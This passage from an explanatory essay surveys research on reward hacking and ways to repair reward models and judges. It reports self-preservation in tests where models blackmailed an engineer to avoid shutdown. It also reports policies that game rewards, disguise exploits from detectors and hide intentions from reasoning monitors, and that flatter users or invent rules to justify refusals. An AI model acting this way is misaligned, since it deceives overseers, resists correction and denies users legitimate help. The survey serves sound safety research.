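Continued challenge can cause practical problems. A reward model can overfit to many similar attacks, the policy and judge can cycle without making progress, and a constitution that changes mid-run leaves the policy with a mixture of old and new rules. Varied attacks, replay and less frequent revision reduce these problems. A more serious problem arises if the policy learns to hide a fault from the judge, or to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Each round would then improve the measurements without improving the policy, and a developer might do better to keep the judge fixed and limit how far the policy can exploit it.

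### When a penalty teaches concealment

Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6, and an exploit earns 1.0 minus a penalty of 1 whenever a detector catches it. If the detector catches an open exploit nine times in ten, the exploit earns 0.1 on average, and training moves the policy away from it. A disguised version that the detector catches two times in ten earns 0.8 on average, more than the honest answer. Training removes the open exploit, but whether honest answers or disguised exploits replace it depends partly on which the policy already writes often enough for training to reinforce. If 100 open exploits become 100 disguised ones, the detector catches 20 instead of 90, although the policy cheats as much as before.

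In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that reasoning models trained against a monitor that read their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

How far this finding applies to reward repair depends on which model is rewarded for evasion. In Adv-RM, only the attacker earns reward for fooling a reward model, and the developers discard the attacker before policy training, so the policy does not learn its evasion skills. The policy can still find other errors in the repaired reward model, as it could with any reward model.

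The Auditor is different because its rating is part of the policy's reward, so a better disguise earns the policy more reward. If the Auditor stays frozen, a disguise that works once will keep working. Updating the Auditor can stop that disguise from working if someone labels the disguised cases correctly, but it also rewards the policy for finding one that is harder to recognise. Concealment is therefore a stronger objection to putting a detector in the reward than to repairing a judge repeatedly.

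If a reward model scores only the final answer, training doesn't directly reward the policy for disguising its reasoning, so a separate monitor of the reasoning may stay informative. Developers can protect that monitor by keeping its findings out of the reward, the selection of training data and the choice of checkpoint. If the detector used in training starts finding fewer exploits but the separate monitor doesn't, a likely explanation is that the policy is hiding exploits from the detector. But training on the monitor's findings would give the policy an incentive to evade the monitor too.

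### Training on scenarios close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of a repair that improved a test score more than it improved general behaviour. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional workplaces where they could pursue a goal by unethical means. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time across three tests, one each for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

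The researchers first trained on scenarios very similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A language-model judge selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Fine-tuning on these transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent.

Selecting transcripts with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers believe this model had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such settings. A judge with that weakness can't reliably choose examples that would correct the same weakness in a policy.

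They then improved the answers by giving the assistant an extra instruction while it generated them, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

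### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset put the user in the dilemma. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. It had no tools and took no action itself. The researchers built the dataset from the constitution:

1. They divided the constitution into sections and generated a difficult situation for each, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
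2. Claude drafted the user's message and then revised it.
3. Claude answered under an instruction to follow the constitution.
4. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match it more closely.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, selected for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
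| Scenarios like the test, with better reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, enlarged | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data therefore matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with 28 times fewer tokens. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives a rate of zero for the advice data, but a later comparison implies about 1 per cent.)

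On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

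The quality of the answers also made a large difference, so these results alone do not show that hard cases should be unlike the test. When the researchers left out the final rewrite of the advice, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, slightly worse than with the plain test-like transcripts. Changing the type of scenario therefore achieved little without better answers. Rewriting the answers to the test-like scenarios in the same way would help separate the two effects, including on the wider assessment.

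### How far the result extends to judges

These experiments changed the policy's training examples and did not repair a judge, so they apply to reward repair only by analogy. A reward model trained on thousands of blackmail scenarios might learn to penalize threatening emails without learning what is wrong with coercion. It would then pass further tests about threatening emails but still reward subtler pressure.

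A supporter of continued challenge could reply that adversarial testing revealed the blackmail problem, and that the mistake was to train on close copies of the test. That seems right. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak, but warn that for a broader fault it removes the symptom developers use to detect the problem. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping whole types of scenario out of training. Holding out individual cases isn't enough, because a new blackmail story is still very close to the old ones.

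Other changes to the training data also helped, and they did not require a search for new failures. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one comparison. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary harmful requests. This led to a small but significant improvement on the tests of workplace misbehaviour, probably because it made the training situations more varied.

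Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that any of this prevents reward hacking. If a training environment rewards cheating, they expect developers to need other methods to make the reward consistent with the constitution. Their experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and their tests cover a limited set of failures. They also can't fully explain why some of the data worked.

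### Practice with many constitutions

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address narrow learning by varying the constitution. They train a model to apply whatever principles it receives rather than memorise one set. The model writes a draft, criticises it against the principles, and then writes a final answer.

The model first learns this format from examples produced largely by GPT-4.1, each with 8 to 15 principles sampled from a pool of 125. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when a language-model judge prefers its final answer to its draft, and when the draft is at least as good as the untrained model's answer. Without the second comparison, the model could earn reward by writing a bad draft and then fixing it.

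The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles they had never seen. A judge from a different model family preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with the untrained models, which received the same principles as instructions. The rate was 66.8 to 86.9 per cent when the untrained models also criticised and revised their answers. The trained models usually won on medical and financial principles too, although one result in finance was indistinguishable from a tie. Most human annotators who compared answers for one of the models also preferred the trained version's.

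Some of the advantage comes from revising more often. One 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over the untrained model's revised answers fell from 66.8 per cent overall to 55.0 per cent in cases where both models had revised, and the 55.0 per cent result could be due to chance. Final answers were also about twice as long on average, though the advantage changed little when the researchers limited the difference in length.

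Reflect-Reasoning could make it easier to revise a constitution, because a model that has learned to apply new principles may not need retraining after each edit. But the training judge stays fixed while the principles vary, so if it overrates some habit under every constitution, sampling more constitutions won't expose the error. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out reward hacking. Their training prompts also include existing red-teaming data, so their results don't show that developers can do without hard cases. The method combines easily with hard cases, since each new one can serve as a training prompt under many constitutions.

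### Scoring random parts of a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the judge and the rubric's text unchanged but varies which criteria count. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. It then scores each of the 16 responses to that prompt by the weighted fraction of the remaining criteria it meets.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make any single criterion a less dependable source of reward. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.25 points on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50 per cent chance of remaining, both responses keep an average advantage of 0.5 points. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and 0.25 for the second, so a trick aimed at one criterion gives a noisier training signal than a broad improvement. The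 paper presents this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. Removing half of the criteria (dropout) raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical ones. The best scores during training were much closer with and without dropout. Dropout reduced reward hacking but did not stop it, since the gold score on science questions still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

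The medical gain may be partly chance. Runs were repeated only for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts. Two runs that dropped half of the criteria averaged 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, while the run that dropped none averaged 23.2. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to explain by variation of this size.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria check the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the paper's main comparisons, but lower in one of the repeat runs on medical prompts.

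Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses instead lowered the average medical score to 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Methods such as DR Tulu, which keep criteria because they separate responses well, could have the same problem, since those criteria may also be the ones that the policy is learning to exploit.

A supporter of continued challenge would say that random subsets of an incomplete rubric are still incomplete. If no criterion penalises false claims, dropout can't add one, but repairing the rubric can. Developers can apply dropout to a repaired rubric, but they should exempt criteria against rare, serious faults. Otherwise, a criterion that took several rounds of attack to discover would be missing from about half of the training steps. The paper suggests separate dropout rates for individual criteria but does not test them.

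### Hiding the correct answer from the verifier

A language model that checks an answer may be misled by seeing the correct answer. If a response reasons about a picture but never states a conclusion, a verifier that sees the picture may work out the conclusion itself and give the response credit for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tries to prevent this for questions about images by restricting what the verifier sees.

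If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies the value given in the response, without seeing the image or the correct value. A program then compares the copied value with the correct one. If the criterion requires interpretation, a language model judges the response against a written reference, again without seeing the image. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so the policy can't compensate by meeting minor criteria.

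In the paper's audit, adding the program reduced acceptance of deliberately deceptive responses from 21.2 to 18.0 per cent, and acceptance of responses without a final answer from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed. Showing the verifier the correct values and the images raised the two acceptance rates to 22.4 and 15.7 per cent.

The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter policy on three datasets. Its average over 15 benchmarks was 77.7 to 78.2 per cent, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when they rewarded only a correct final answer. The additional criteria, the restricted evidence or both could explain the improvement. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably somewhat too high.

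The defended verifier still accepted almost one in five deceptive responses, which is a strong argument for continued challenge. Exact comparison doesn't help when the language model extracts a value that the response never gave. On deceptive responses, false acceptances were more common for criteria checked by the program (21.4 per cent) than for those that required interpretation (13.7 per cent), although the criteria were different. Developers could correct the extracted values in these cases and retrain the model on them. Restricted evidence would still be useful afterwards because it removes a shortcut that the language model would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

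### Reducing updates that a small change would reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that changes how the policy uses the scores. It targets errors that move a response across its group's average score, because these errors make training push the policy in the wrong direction.

Let $A_j$ be the difference between response $j$'s score and the group average. The reward model computes its score by applying a set of weights to a list of internal features $h_j$, whose group average is $\bar h$. The smallest change in those weights that can reverse the sign of $A_j$ has size

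$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies the response's contribution to training by

$$\rho_j = 1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how large a change the method allows for. Suppose two responses score 0.4 above average, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the first is 2 units from the average features, $\Delta_j$ is 0.2 and its contribution halves. If the second is 8 units away, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and its multiplier is −1. Training then makes the second response less likely, although the reward model scored it above average.

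Such reversals can be common. The researchers choose $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a preset share of responses has a negative multiplier, and in one set of experiments that share was 40 per cent. The method could therefore discourage some responses that are unusual because they are very good.

The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's response to a human-written reference. The alternatives in the last column include ensembles and methods that change the reward model's training.

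| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
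| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

On general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter policy write summaries, where a method that changes the reward model's training did much better. The researchers chose each method's settings using the gold judge, which a developer without a reliable one couldn't do.

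The calculation adds almost no training time and needs neither a second reward model nor the original preference data. But it doesn't replace the drift penalty. When that penalty was very small (0.001), the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training.

A supporter of continued challenge would object that an error can be stable. If annotators consistently overrated lists, the reward model may prefer lists so strongly that no small change reverses the preference, and SignCert-PO will leave updates that favor lists almost unchanged. Correcting that error requires new labels. SignCert-PO can still run alongside that correction, because it recalculates $\Delta_j$ from the current reward model. Ono and colleagues also report combining it with methods that change the reward model's training.

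### Adding responses to unrelated prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model once, before policy training, without searching for its errors. It adds responses written for other prompts to the training comparisons, so that the reward model learns which response suits the prompt instead of relying on features such as length or formatting. For example, when the question is about photosynthesis, a short answer about photosynthesis should beat a long, neatly formatted answer about taxes. Length and formatting alone would give the wrong ranking, so the reward model has to take the question into account.

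The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. The researchers then used the ordinary and the improved reward model to train policies by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.5 per cent with the ordinary model and 52.5 per cent with the improved one. The adjustment makes longer answers an unlikely explanation for this large gain. But direct preference optimisation learns from ranked pairs, so the result doesn't show how long the reward model would withstand a policy that keeps searching for high scores.

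The supporter replies that many exploits depend on the prompt. A policy may agree with a user's mistaken opinion, or invent a rule to justify refusing a question, and in both cases it is responding to the prompt. Either response would lose its appeal if attached to another prompt, so the added comparisons with unrelated responses do little to train the reward model to penalize it under the original one. Developers could correct this by deliberately generating cases of flattery and false justification and including them in the same training set as the unrelated responses.

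### Combining fixed defences with new hard cases

Fixed defences cover only the errors their designers foresaw, which is the general objection to them, but the designers don't have to predict each exploit. Someone using dropout needs to expect that some criteria will be easy to exploit, but doesn't need to know which ones. RRM likewise works against any feature that makes a response look good regardless of the prompt. Continued searches such as those of Adv-RM and RubricArmor also miss some errors.

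Fixed defences can also make continued repair more effective. If dropout or SignCert-PO slows the decline, developers have more time to make a repair before the policy has overoptimised too badly to recover, as some policies did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

SignCert-PO requires a reward model with a final layer of weights, so it doesn't apply directly to a rubric graded by a language model. Dropout can interfere with a rule that gives no reward to responses that fail an essential criterion, because a response that fails the criterion can earn full reward on any step where dropout removes it. Developers who use both can avoid this by applying dropout only to non-essential criteria.
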